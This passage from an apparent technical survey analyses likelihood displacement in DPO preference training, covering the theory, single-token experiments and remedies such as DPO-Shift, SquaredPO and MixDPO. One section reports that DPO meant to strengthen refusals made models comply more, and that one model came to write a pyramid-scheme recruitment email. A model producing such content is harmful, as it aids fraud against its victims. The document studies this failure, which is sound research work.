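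Additional prompts can also reduce a chosen response's probability, as Razin and colleagues prove for one-token responses. Suppose that "Yes" is chosen for prompt A and that "blue" is chosen over "red" for prompt B. The effect of the second pair on "Yes" is proportional to

$$\big[\pi_\theta(\text{red} \mid A) - \pi_\theta(\text{blue} \mid A)\big]\,\langle h_A, h_B\rangle.$$

If the model gives "blue" a probability of 3% and "red" 1% after prompt A, the bracket is −0.02. The embeddings of prompts usually have a positive inner product, so training on prompt B makes "Yes" slightly less likely after prompt A. If "Yes" were the rejected response for prompt B, the bracket would contain an extra −1 and the effect would usually be much larger. A dataset with thousands of pairs can therefore lower the probability of a chosen response through many small effects, as well as through a few pairs that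 reject the same response.

A response can also lose probability because it loses most of its comparisons. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that one small step of DPO makes a response more likely if it won a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the current implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it won a smaller share. The probability of a response that never appears in the data does not change.

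At the start of DPO, every predicted win rate is 50%. A response that won one of four comparisons has an actual win rate of 25%, so DPO has to lower its probability to fit the preferences, even though it is the chosen response in one pair.

The theorem can't explain displacement when each response appears in only one pair. The chosen response then has an actual win rate of 100%, which is always higher than the predicted rate, so its probability should always rise. The proof treats each response as if training could adjust it separately, which leaves out the inner product between the gradients.

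Kim and colleagues also measured interactions between responses, using 64 prompts with contrasting responses from GPT-4o. After one training step on a single pair, the probability of the chosen response typically rose and that of the rejected one fell. A reworded version of the chosen response also became more likely, while the probability of an independently written one barely changed. After one step on all the pairs together, many chosen responses became less likely. The researchers attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses to different prompts. Interactions between pairs can therefore cause displacement even when training on each pair alone would raise the probability of its chosen response.

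### Entanglement or squeezing?

Squeezing should cause the most displacement when the rejected response is very unlikely, which is more common in off-policy data. Entanglement should cause the most when the two responses are alike and the rejected gradient is larger, which can happen even if the model would readily write both. Squeezing should therefore be weaker in on-policy pairs, but entanglement may be stronger.

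The two explanations overlap, because the inner product of the gradients includes every first-order effect that pushing down the rejected response has on the chosen one. Squeezing contributes to it if the push raises the probability of the model's most likely next word in both contexts and the chosen response uses a different word. An unlikely rejected token also has a large residual, which tends to make the rejected gradient larger and the condition for displacement easier to meet.

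This overlap makes some of the evidence hard to interpret. Ren and Sutherland's extra training on the rejected responses before DPO slowed the fall. Squeezing predicts this, but so does entanglement, because the extra training should have shrunk the gradients from the rejected responses. The CHES test is ambiguous too, because squeezing can act at more positions when the rejected responses are longer.

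The sentiment experiment better distinguishes squeezing from entanglement. SFT had probably made the shared ending likely after either label, so squeezing should have had little effect on those words. Yet with the ending added, the probability of the chosen answer fell instead of rising, and it fell further when the ending was longer. This favours entanglement as the cause of the fall here, although the evidence comes from one small model and an artificial task.

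## Where does the lost probability go, and when does that do harm?

A fall in the chosen response's probability does harm only if worse responses become more likely. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, such as the same answer in different words. They call it catastrophic when those responses are much worse, such as an answer with the opposite meaning.

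If the chosen and rejected responses together lose probability, responses outside the pair must gain it, as Cho, Oh and colleagues point out in *Rethinking DPO* (2025). For long responses, this amount is tiny, so the model's behaviour changes mainly because the same update also moves probability among the other responses. Other responses can also gain probability without displacement. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen responses became more likely during DPO, but so did a non-preferred output that was already likely after SFT.

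### Following the probability of a single token

The lost probability is easier to trace when each response is a single token, because the chosen token can hold nearly all the probability. Razin and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind, including the one with "Yes" and "No", each with 100 steps of DPO after a short SFT stage. They left out any run in which the loss rose. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability and some of the tokens whose probability rose. A word with a space in front of it counts as a separate token from the same word without one.

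| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in the chosen token | Gains with a similar meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
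| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall, 0.96, was harmless because Llama-3-8B had moved almost all the probability to "yes" and " yes" by the end of training, so its answer differed only in capitalisation or spacing. The harmful gains occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40.

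As with "good" and "great", the tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings align with $W_c - W_r$. If "Yes" is chosen over "No", this difference keeps what distinguishes agreement from disagreement, so other forms of "yes" gain. But if "No" is chosen over "Never", the subtraction can cancel most of what makes both answers negative.

The researchers split $W_c - W_r$ into a part along $W_c$ and a part perpendicular to it, to see how much of the chosen token's direction survives. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the lengths were 0.16 and 3.14, so almost none of the update lay along the direction of "No". But the perpendicular part was longer for all six pairs in the table, including the three with only benign gains. The perpendicular part therefore shows how probability can go to unrelated tokens, but it doesn't predict when it will.

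The harmful gains were also temporary. By step 25, " no" had gained 0.90 in OLMo-1B, and by step 100 the largest gains in every setting had gone to forms of the chosen answer. The table shows the largest falls between any two steps, so a fall can follow an earlier rise. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" gained 0.87 in the first five steps when trained against "No", and after its fall its probability was still 0.18 higher than at the start. However, an ordinary training run uses each pair only once or a few times, so the early steps may better reflect what happens in practice.

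### Training a model to refuse can make it comply

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in a realistic task, training models to refuse harmful requests. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and used 85% for training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one of the two was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model decided which was chosen.

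Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused most of these prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on the test prompts were similar. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original responses were short refusals that offered other help, but after training on such pairs the model wrote the email.

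Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so a poor choice between the two refusals can't be the main cause. A more likely cause is that the refusals were so alike that lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of refusing in general. Training only on pairs with two refusals did reduce refusals, as this explanation predicts, but so did training only on pairs with two compliant answers. If DPO only suppressed what the two responses had in common, training on two compliant answers should have made compliance less likely, so part of the drop in refusals must have another cause.

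The learning rate may have contributed, since Razin and colleagues used the largest one that kept training stable. In the similar experiment by Luo and colleagues, plain DPO lowered Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate by less than two percentage points.

### Comparing the remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three changes. The first added an SFT term for the chosen response. The second replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled ones, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, the pairs whose two responses had the least similar representations in the model.

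| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |

In the filtered run, the chosen refusals became much less likely, yet the models refused more often. The lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals, so this displacement was benign. In the original run on Gemma-2B-IT, the probability of the chosen responses fell only slightly more than in the filtered run, but the model became much more compliant.

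Filtering kept about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch of 32, so the models also received much less training. Less training could explain a smaller drop in refusals but not an increase. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, while keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest scores, so the filter mostly selected pairs whose answers differed in the way the training was meant to teach.

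The SFT term did worse than filtering, even though it had been tuned for the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. It also makes the training more like supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and an SFT coefficient of 1, the values used for Gemma-2B-IT, the SFT term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. This ratio grows with the margin, because DPO's weight on the pair shrinks while the SFT coefficient stays fixed.

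Training on pairs with a clear contrast can still damage aspects of the response that the contrast leaves out. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, using pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer. DPO improved the models' decisions about when to refuse but made the refusals worse. After DPO, the models still refused every harmful prompt and wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones, but 94–95% of the refusals were of low quality. With SFT alone, 32% or 45% of the responses to harmful prompts were of medium or high quality, depending on the training data.

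### How much of the fall comes from a few tokens?

A response can lose most of its probability at a handful of positions. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, examined this by comparing each token's log-probability before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the worst-hit token in a response typically fell by about 10, making it 22,000 times less likely. The figures for two other models show how much such outliers contribute:

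| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that fell by more than 2 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Average change in those tokens | −4.09 | −5.90 |
| Average change in all tokens | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Outliers' share of the net fall | 68% | 68% |

Many of the outliers have little to do with the content of an answer. In Mistral, the most common were full stops, line breaks, commas and words such as "the" and "and". In OLMo, about a fifth were line breaks or other white space. A full stop can become very unlikely because the model now tends to continue the sentence, which may produce an equally good answer.

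Im and colleagues offer this as the reason generation improves despite displacement. One token whose log-probability falls by 10 lowers the log-probability of the whole response as much as 200 tokens that each fall by 0.05. When the model writes its own answer, it can choose a different token at that position and continue almost as before.

The explanation is plausible, but the 68% overstates how concentrated the fall is. Some tokens' gains offset other tokens' losses, which makes the net fall smaller than the total losses, so the tokens that fell most will account for a large share of it in almost any distribution. If Mistral's token changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the 4.9% of tokens that fell most would still have accounted for about 40% of the net fall.

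Displacement can also do harm when it is concentrated in a few tokens. In a refusal that begins "I cannot", the word "cannot" largely determines what follows. If probability moves from "cannot" to "can", the model may comply instead of refusing, even though the probability of each later token, given the tokens before it, is unchanged.

Im and colleagues also tested a remedy, N-DPO. It uses length-normalised probabilities and adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two responses moves away from its starting value:

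$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Win rate before training | After DPO | After N-DPO | Test scores, DPO | Test scores, N-DPO |
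|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

In Llama, N-DPO made the extreme falls much smaller, as intended. In Mistral it made them larger, with the average outlier falling by 6.02 instead of 4.09. In OLMo the average outlier fell by less, but there were more than twice as many outliers. The average token in Mistral and OLMo also lost more probability under N-DPO than under DPO, yet both models scored better, so reducing displacement can't explain their improvement. Some of that improvement may come from length normalisation, since the penalty added only 0.7 to 1.9 points to the win rates in a separate comparison where both versions were length-normalised.

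### Why instruction tuning usually survives displacement

Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, because DPO has improved many models at following instructions and on benchmarks. This is probably because most requests have many good answers. If a recipe becomes less likely in one wording, the model can give it in another. Kim and colleagues found that a single training step can even raise the probability of a reworded chosen response. When a refusal of a harmful request loses probability, that probability is less likely to go to another good response, because the main alternative to refusing is to comply.

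Squeezing moves probability towards the model's most likely tokens, which usually form a reasonable answer after competent pretraining and SFT. The shift is dangerous when those tokens instead produce the behaviour that training was meant to remove.

Instruction tuning may also look safer than it is, because a win rate on chat prompts can miss damage to other abilities. In Im and colleagues' experiment, plain DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate but lowered its score on ARC Easy, a test of school science, by 9.5 points. This drop may come from other effects of training as well as displacement.

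### What a practitioner can learn from the chosen probability

When the probability of a chosen response falls, the model has become less likely to reproduce that exact text, but the fall doesn't show what it will write instead. In the filtered refusal run, the model's new responses were what the researchers wanted.

A model can get worse at some tasks even when the probability of the chosen responses holds steady. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on pairs about financial filings, using length-normalised DPO with an SFT term. The chosen responses' implicit reward stayed almost flat, and more than 96% of the margin came from pushing the rejected responses down. Accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed, but accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on a task that required the model to reply with one of five labels. None of the pairs covered that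 task, and most favoured long analytical answers. Yuan leaves the cause open, because the study has no run without the SFT term.

The margin can be just as misleading. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes an attempt to use DPO to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The trained model ranked almost every training pair correctly, but the responses it generated didn't change, even on the training prompts. The researchers suggest that the dataset was too small to overcome the model's strong tendency to comply.

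The most direct check is to generate responses during training and judge them, including on tasks that the pairs don't cover. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) propose two warning signs that need less computation. They tested them on Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Both signs use the ten most likely tokens at each position of the chosen response.

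One sign is a fall in the entropy of those ten tokens, a measure of how evenly probability is spread among them. As the chosen response loses probability, entropy should rise at first because the chosen tokens' lead over the alternatives shrinks. If entropy then falls, other tokens have probably overtaken the chosen ones. Entropy also falls when a model becomes more confident in the chosen tokens, so you need the chosen probability to tell the two cases apart.

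The other sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the model more likely to sample unusual tokens. Its output can then become more random or switch languages mid-answer. Shi and colleagues found that both signs reliably accompanied declining performance under several forms of regularisation.

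## Does keeping the chosen response likely produce a better model?

If the fall in the chosen response's probability limits what preference optimisation can achieve, a loss that prevents it should produce a better model. Researchers have proposed several such losses since 2024. Their results are only a rough test of this, because each loss also changes how fast the margin grows and how far the model moves from the reference.

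### Two weights and a band of ratios

Many of these losses differ from DPO only in how strongly they push on each response. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, point out that any loss that depends only on the two log-probabilities moves the parameters in the direction

$$w_c\, g_c - w_r\, g_r.$$

The model and the data determine the gradients $g_c$ and $g_r$, so the choice of loss affects only the weights $w_c$ and $w_r$. In DPO, both weights equal $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

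When the inner product of the gradients is positive, a small step lowers the rejected response without lowering the chosen one if the ratio of the weights lies in this band:

$$\frac{\langle g_c, g_r\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{w_c}{w_r} \;\le\; \frac{\|g_r\|^2}{\langle g_c, g_r\rangle}.$$

The probabilities of both responses fall if the ratio is below the band and rise if it is above. In the earlier example, the squared norms were 4 for the chosen response and 16 for the rejected one, and the inner product was 6, so the band runs from 1.5 to 2.67. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below this band, so both probabilities fall.

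The band narrows as the gradients become more aligned. At the example's cosine similarity of 0.75, its upper edge is 78% above its lower edge. At 0.95, the difference is only 11%, which leaves little room to separate the responses.

### Strengthening the push on the chosen response

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

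$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\hat r(y_c)\big)\Big).$$

If the implicit rewards of a pair have fallen to −1 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the DPO loss is 0.13. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty raises the loss to 3.05, above the 0.69 at which training starts. Letting both responses fall in this way still widens the margin, but it now increases the loss. The gradient weight on the chosen response is $1 + \lambda$ times the weight on the rejected one while the chosen response is below its reference probability, and the two weights are equal otherwise.

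The other remedy from 2024 adds a log-likelihood term for the chosen response, as in SFT:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

Some versions divide the added term by the response's length. The ratio of the weights is now $1 + \alpha / (\beta\,\sigma(-m))$, which grows with the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the ratio is 1.2 at the start, 1.8 at a margin of 2 and 6.6 at a margin of 4. If the gradients in the example stayed the same, the ratio would start below the band, pass through it and end above it. Chen and colleagues observed a drift towards the upper edge, and sometimes past it, in contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which adds this term to a version of DPO without a reference model.

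*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* introduced the added term and tested it on mathematics problems. With the term, correct solutions became more likely, and Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K reached 73.1% after one round, compared with 61.8% with plain DPO.

Both remedies removed most of DPO's gain on general chat when Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The win rate was 3.7% before preference training and 9.4% after plain DPO, but only 4.5% with DPO-Positive and 4.3% with the added log-likelihood term. Filtering out pairs with high CHES scores, which had worked for refusals, also gave a lower win rate than plain DPO.

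The comparison gives only one result per remedy, so poorly chosen coefficients could explain part of this. The data also differ from those the remedies were designed for. The mathematics experiment used correct solutions that the model had written itself, and Pal's group focused on pairs that differ by only a few edits. The chosen responses in UltraFeedback come from a mixture of other models, so making them more likely may not improve the model much.

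### Weakening the push on the rejected response

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - f\, \hat r(y_r)\big).$$

The ratio of the weights becomes $1/f$, so in the example $f$ has to be 0.67 or lower to keep the chosen response's probability from falling.

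Yang and colleagues prove that this has a price. Compare one small step of DPO-Shift with one small step of DPO from the same parameters, and suppose that both give the pair the same overall weight, as they do at the start of training. DPO-Shift then leaves the chosen log-probability higher by an amount proportional to

$$(1-f)\,\langle g_c, g_r\rangle,$$

and changes the growth of the gap between the responses by an amount proportional to

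$$(1-f)\,\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big).$$

In the example with $f = 0.6$, the chosen response's change rises from −2 to +0.4, but the gap grows by 4 instead of 8. The signs of the theorem's expressions depend on the data. On UltraFeedback test pairs, using Llama 3-8B after SFT, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the expression for the gap was negative for 81.7%. So for most pairs, DPO-Shift makes the chosen response more likely than DPO would, but separates the two responses less.

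Adjusting $f$ changes how much the chosen response is protected, so the experiments can show how quality changes as that protection increases. The researchers trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers a judge model grades out of 10.

| Setting | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
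| $f = 0.7$ | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO ($f = 1$) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Smaller values of $f$ gave the chosen responses higher probabilities, but the smallest value produced the worst DPO-Shift model. A moderate reduction may have helped Llama slightly. Yang and colleagues also tried schedules that change $f$ during training, bringing the total to 16 settings. Of these, 7 beat DPO on Llama and 3 on Qwen. If none of the settings affected quality, about half should beat DPO by chance.

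A large change in the chosen probability can also barely affect quality. At $f = 0.95$, the geometric mean token probability in unseen chosen responses was 22%, compared with 5% under DPO. However, the MT-Bench score was slightly lower than DPO's with Llama and equal to it with Qwen.

DPO-Shift did better in a test where Llama 3.3 70B judged which model's answer was closer in meaning to a reference answer from the dataset. With $f$ close to 1, DPO-Shift consistently won. But this test partly rewards resemblance to the chosen responses, which the method increases. Yang and colleagues also found that the DPO model tended to write longer and less meaningful answers, so some of DPO-Shift's advantage may come from writing shorter ones.

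With a stronger downward push ($f = 1.05$), Llama soon produced unreadable text. Too strong a push can therefore ruin a model, although making it weaker than in DPO brings little or no further benefit.

### Steering training into the band

A fixed coefficient can't keep the ratio of the weights in the band, because the gradients differ between pairs and change during training. Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, which adjusts the weights as training proceeds. Its target ratio is $\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. If the current ratio is too low, calibration raises the chosen response's weight and lowers the rejected one's by the same factor.

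In the example, the target is 2. Calibration multiplies DPO's push on the chosen response by 1.41 and divides its push on the rejected one by 1.41. The chosen response's log-probability then rises by 1.4 instead of falling by 2, and the rejected response's falls by 2.8 instead of 10. To save computation, the method estimates the gradient norms from parameters near the output and averages them over recent steps.

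Calibration usually had the intended effect on the probabilities. In Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio stayed inside the band for more of training, and the chosen response's probability held steady or fell less, often after an initial dip. The table gives average scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, four for Pythia and six for the other models.

| Model | DPO | DPO with calibration |
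|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, 1 epoch | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Mistral-7B, 1 epoch | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 2 epochs | 36.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 epoch | 44.8 | 45.3 |

Calibration's 12-point gain on Mistral came mainly from avoiding a collapse, since a baseline that appears to be the model before DPO averaged 36.1. After one epoch, plain DPO scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives about 25%, but its GSM8K score was normal. Its scores on ARC and two other benchmarks matched, to two decimal places, those of a run with a different loss that scored zero on both mathematics tests. After two epochs, the DPO model showed no collapse. Displacement would hardly produce this pattern, so a fault in training or evaluation seems more likely.

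The Pythia-2.8B results are better evidence. Besides the gain in the table, the calibrated model won 70.6% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge. However, the learning rate was more than 300 times that of the Mistral runs, so plain DPO may have changed the model too much.

Even on Pythia, good benchmark scores didn't depend on staying in the band. Direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), which scores the two responses with separate terms instead of a shared margin, had the highest average, 29.6. Its ratio lay visibly outside the band, and calibration lowered its average to 28.3. Uncalibrated CPO, which tends to raise the probabilities of both responses, averaged 29.2 and beat calibrated DPO.

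### Changing the penalty for leaving the reference model

Another approach goes back to the derivation of DPO and replaces the KL divergence. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, study penalties of the form

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

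The generating function $f$, unrelated to the number $f$ in DPO-Shift, sets the penalty for each ratio, with $f(1) = 0$. The KL divergence uses $f(t) = t \log t$. Repeating DPO's derivation with a general $f$ gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_c) - \beta f'(t_r)\big).$$

For the KL divergence, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$. The constant 1 cancels, which leaves the DPO loss. Pipano and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity. The best model then never gives any response a probability of zero, so the reward can always be written in terms of probabilities. Earlier work also required $f$ to be convex, but this is unnecessary.

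The same loss can also be derived from another problem that bears on displacement, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose that $f$ has a single minimum at $c$, where $c$ is at most 1, and that some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response in it. Then every optimal solution of this problem gives each response in the dataset at most $c$ times its reference probability.

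Moving probability from a response in the dataset to the better one outside it doesn't reduce the average reward and adds no penalty outside the dataset. As long as the probability of the response in the dataset is above $c$ times its reference value, lowering it can also reduce the penalty. A penalty can therefore counteract displacement only if its generating function has its minimum at 1 or above.

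The KL penalty fails this test. Its slope, $\log t + 1$, is zero at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. A response that keeps its reference probability contributes nothing to the penalty, while one that falls to 37% of it contributes −0.37, so the fall reduces the penalty. In a full KL divergence, the terms for responses that gain probability offset this reduction, but the second problem omits those terms.

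A fall to 37% lowers a log-probability by only 1, but the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 under plain DPO in the main test of Gate-DPO. The theorem therefore explains the direction of displacement but not most of its size. It also covers only optimal solutions, not the path that training takes.

Pipano and colleagues then built a loss, SquaredPO, from $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t = 1$. It resembles DPO with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta / t_y$ for each response $y$, so the effective $\beta$ doubles if a response becomes half as likely.

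They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with $\beta = 0.01$, and used GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries from before and after training. The table also includes χPO, an existing method whose generating function has its minimum at 0.57.

| Epochs | DPO (minimum at 0.37) | χPO (0.57) | SquaredPO (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
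| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but it hardly improved on the original model at any stage. After one epoch, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.2%, against 29.6% for DPO, and the two were level on MT-Bench. The researchers used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO.

Chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, though by less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. A minimum at 1 or above is thus necessary for resisting displacement, but nobody has shown it to be sufficient. For instance, overlapping gradients can still lower the chosen response's probability.

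SquaredPO may also be robust simply because it stops training early. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability stays the same and the rejected response's falls by 6. At $\beta = 0.01$, SquaredPO's margin is already about 24, so its weight on the pair is close to zero. DPO's margin would be only 0.06, so its weight would still be almost as large as at the start of training. A larger $\beta$ or fewer epochs might make DPO just as robust.

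### Imitating the chosen response in hard pairs

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, changes the loss only for hard pairs, meaning those whose two responses have similar quality ratings in the dataset. It first trains on the other pairs with DPO, from the largest rating gap to the smallest. It then trains on the hard pairs with SFT on the chosen response, which removes the downward push on the rejected response.

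A threshold of 0.5 on the rating gap sent 7,387 of about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs to SFT. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 5.1% to 7.7%. But on Arena-Hard, Llama's score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, while Mistral's barely changed.

Training Llama to imitate more of the chosen responses lowered its win rate. A threshold of 1 sent about 18,700 pairs to SFT and gave a win rate of 6.5%. A threshold of 1.5 sent about half the pairs and gave 3.8%, almost exactly the score before preference training. SFT on the chosen responses of the whole dataset gave 0.3%. If models improved because chosen responses became more probable, the win rate should have risen as more pairs went to SFT.

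The gain at the best threshold is also fragile. When the researchers swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, the win rate dropped to 8.7%, below plain DPO. They also chose MixDPO's learning rate by its results on the same benchmark, while the baselines for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback were models that others had already trained. A comparison on a smaller dataset was fairer, because they chose every method's learning rate from the same five values. MixDPO still did better there, with 9.2% against 2.9% for DPO.

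Answer length may explain part of the result. Without length control, MixDPO's win rate on Llama was 36.7%, more than double its controlled score, which suggests that its answers were long. SelectiveDPO, which also trains from easy pairs to hard ones but discards the hardest, reached 30.4% without length control and 8.9% with it. So most of the uncontrolled gain doesn't require an SFT stage. Pang and colleagues suggest that the SFT stage counteracts overly long answers, which would be a change of style rather than a benefit of keeping the chosen responses likely.

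### Probability and quality side by side

| Method | Model and test | Did the chosen response stop falling? | DPO | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | not reported | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Added log-likelihood term | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | not reported | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| Added log-likelihood term | Llama-2-70B-Chat, GSM8K | yes | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | Llama 3-8B, MT-Bench | fell less | 6.51 | 6.44 |
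| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | Qwen 2-7B, MT-Bench | fell less | 6.88 | 6.88 |
| SquaredPO, 1 epoch | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | no, but fell less | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| SquaredPO, 4 epochs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries | no, but fell less | 34.7% | 51.0% |
| Reward calibration | Pythia-2.8B, four benchmarks | mostly | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Reward calibration | Qwen2.5-7B, six benchmarks | mostly | 44.8 | 45.3 |
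| MixDPO | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | not reported | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| MixDPO | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | not reported | 20.4% | 16.6% |

Model quality doesn't consistently track the probability of the chosen response. Where plain DPO was already working on general chat, keeping that probability from falling changed little or made the model worse. It helped most clearly when DPO had trained the model too much, as in the four-epoch run on summaries and perhaps the Pythia runs with their high learning rate. In those cases, the steep fall in probability may be a symptom of excessive training, in which case a gentler loss would help even if the fall itself did no harm.

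Gate-DPO and SFT on both responses are consistent with this interpretation. Each reduces the damage from pushing probabilities down, and their clearest effect was to preserve the probability of unrelated text.

The exceptions are tasks where few responses are acceptable, so displacement is more likely to do harm. The added log-likelihood term helped in mathematics, and in Razin and colleagues' experiment it stopped DPO from reducing refusals. Even in these tasks, the benefit may not come from keeping the chosen response probable, because the added term also trains the model to imitate good responses.

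A cleaner test would compare losses at the same margin and the same KL divergence from the reference model, and tune each loss with equal effort. The trained models would then differ mainly in the probability they assign to the chosen responses.

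## Why does training on the model's own responses help?

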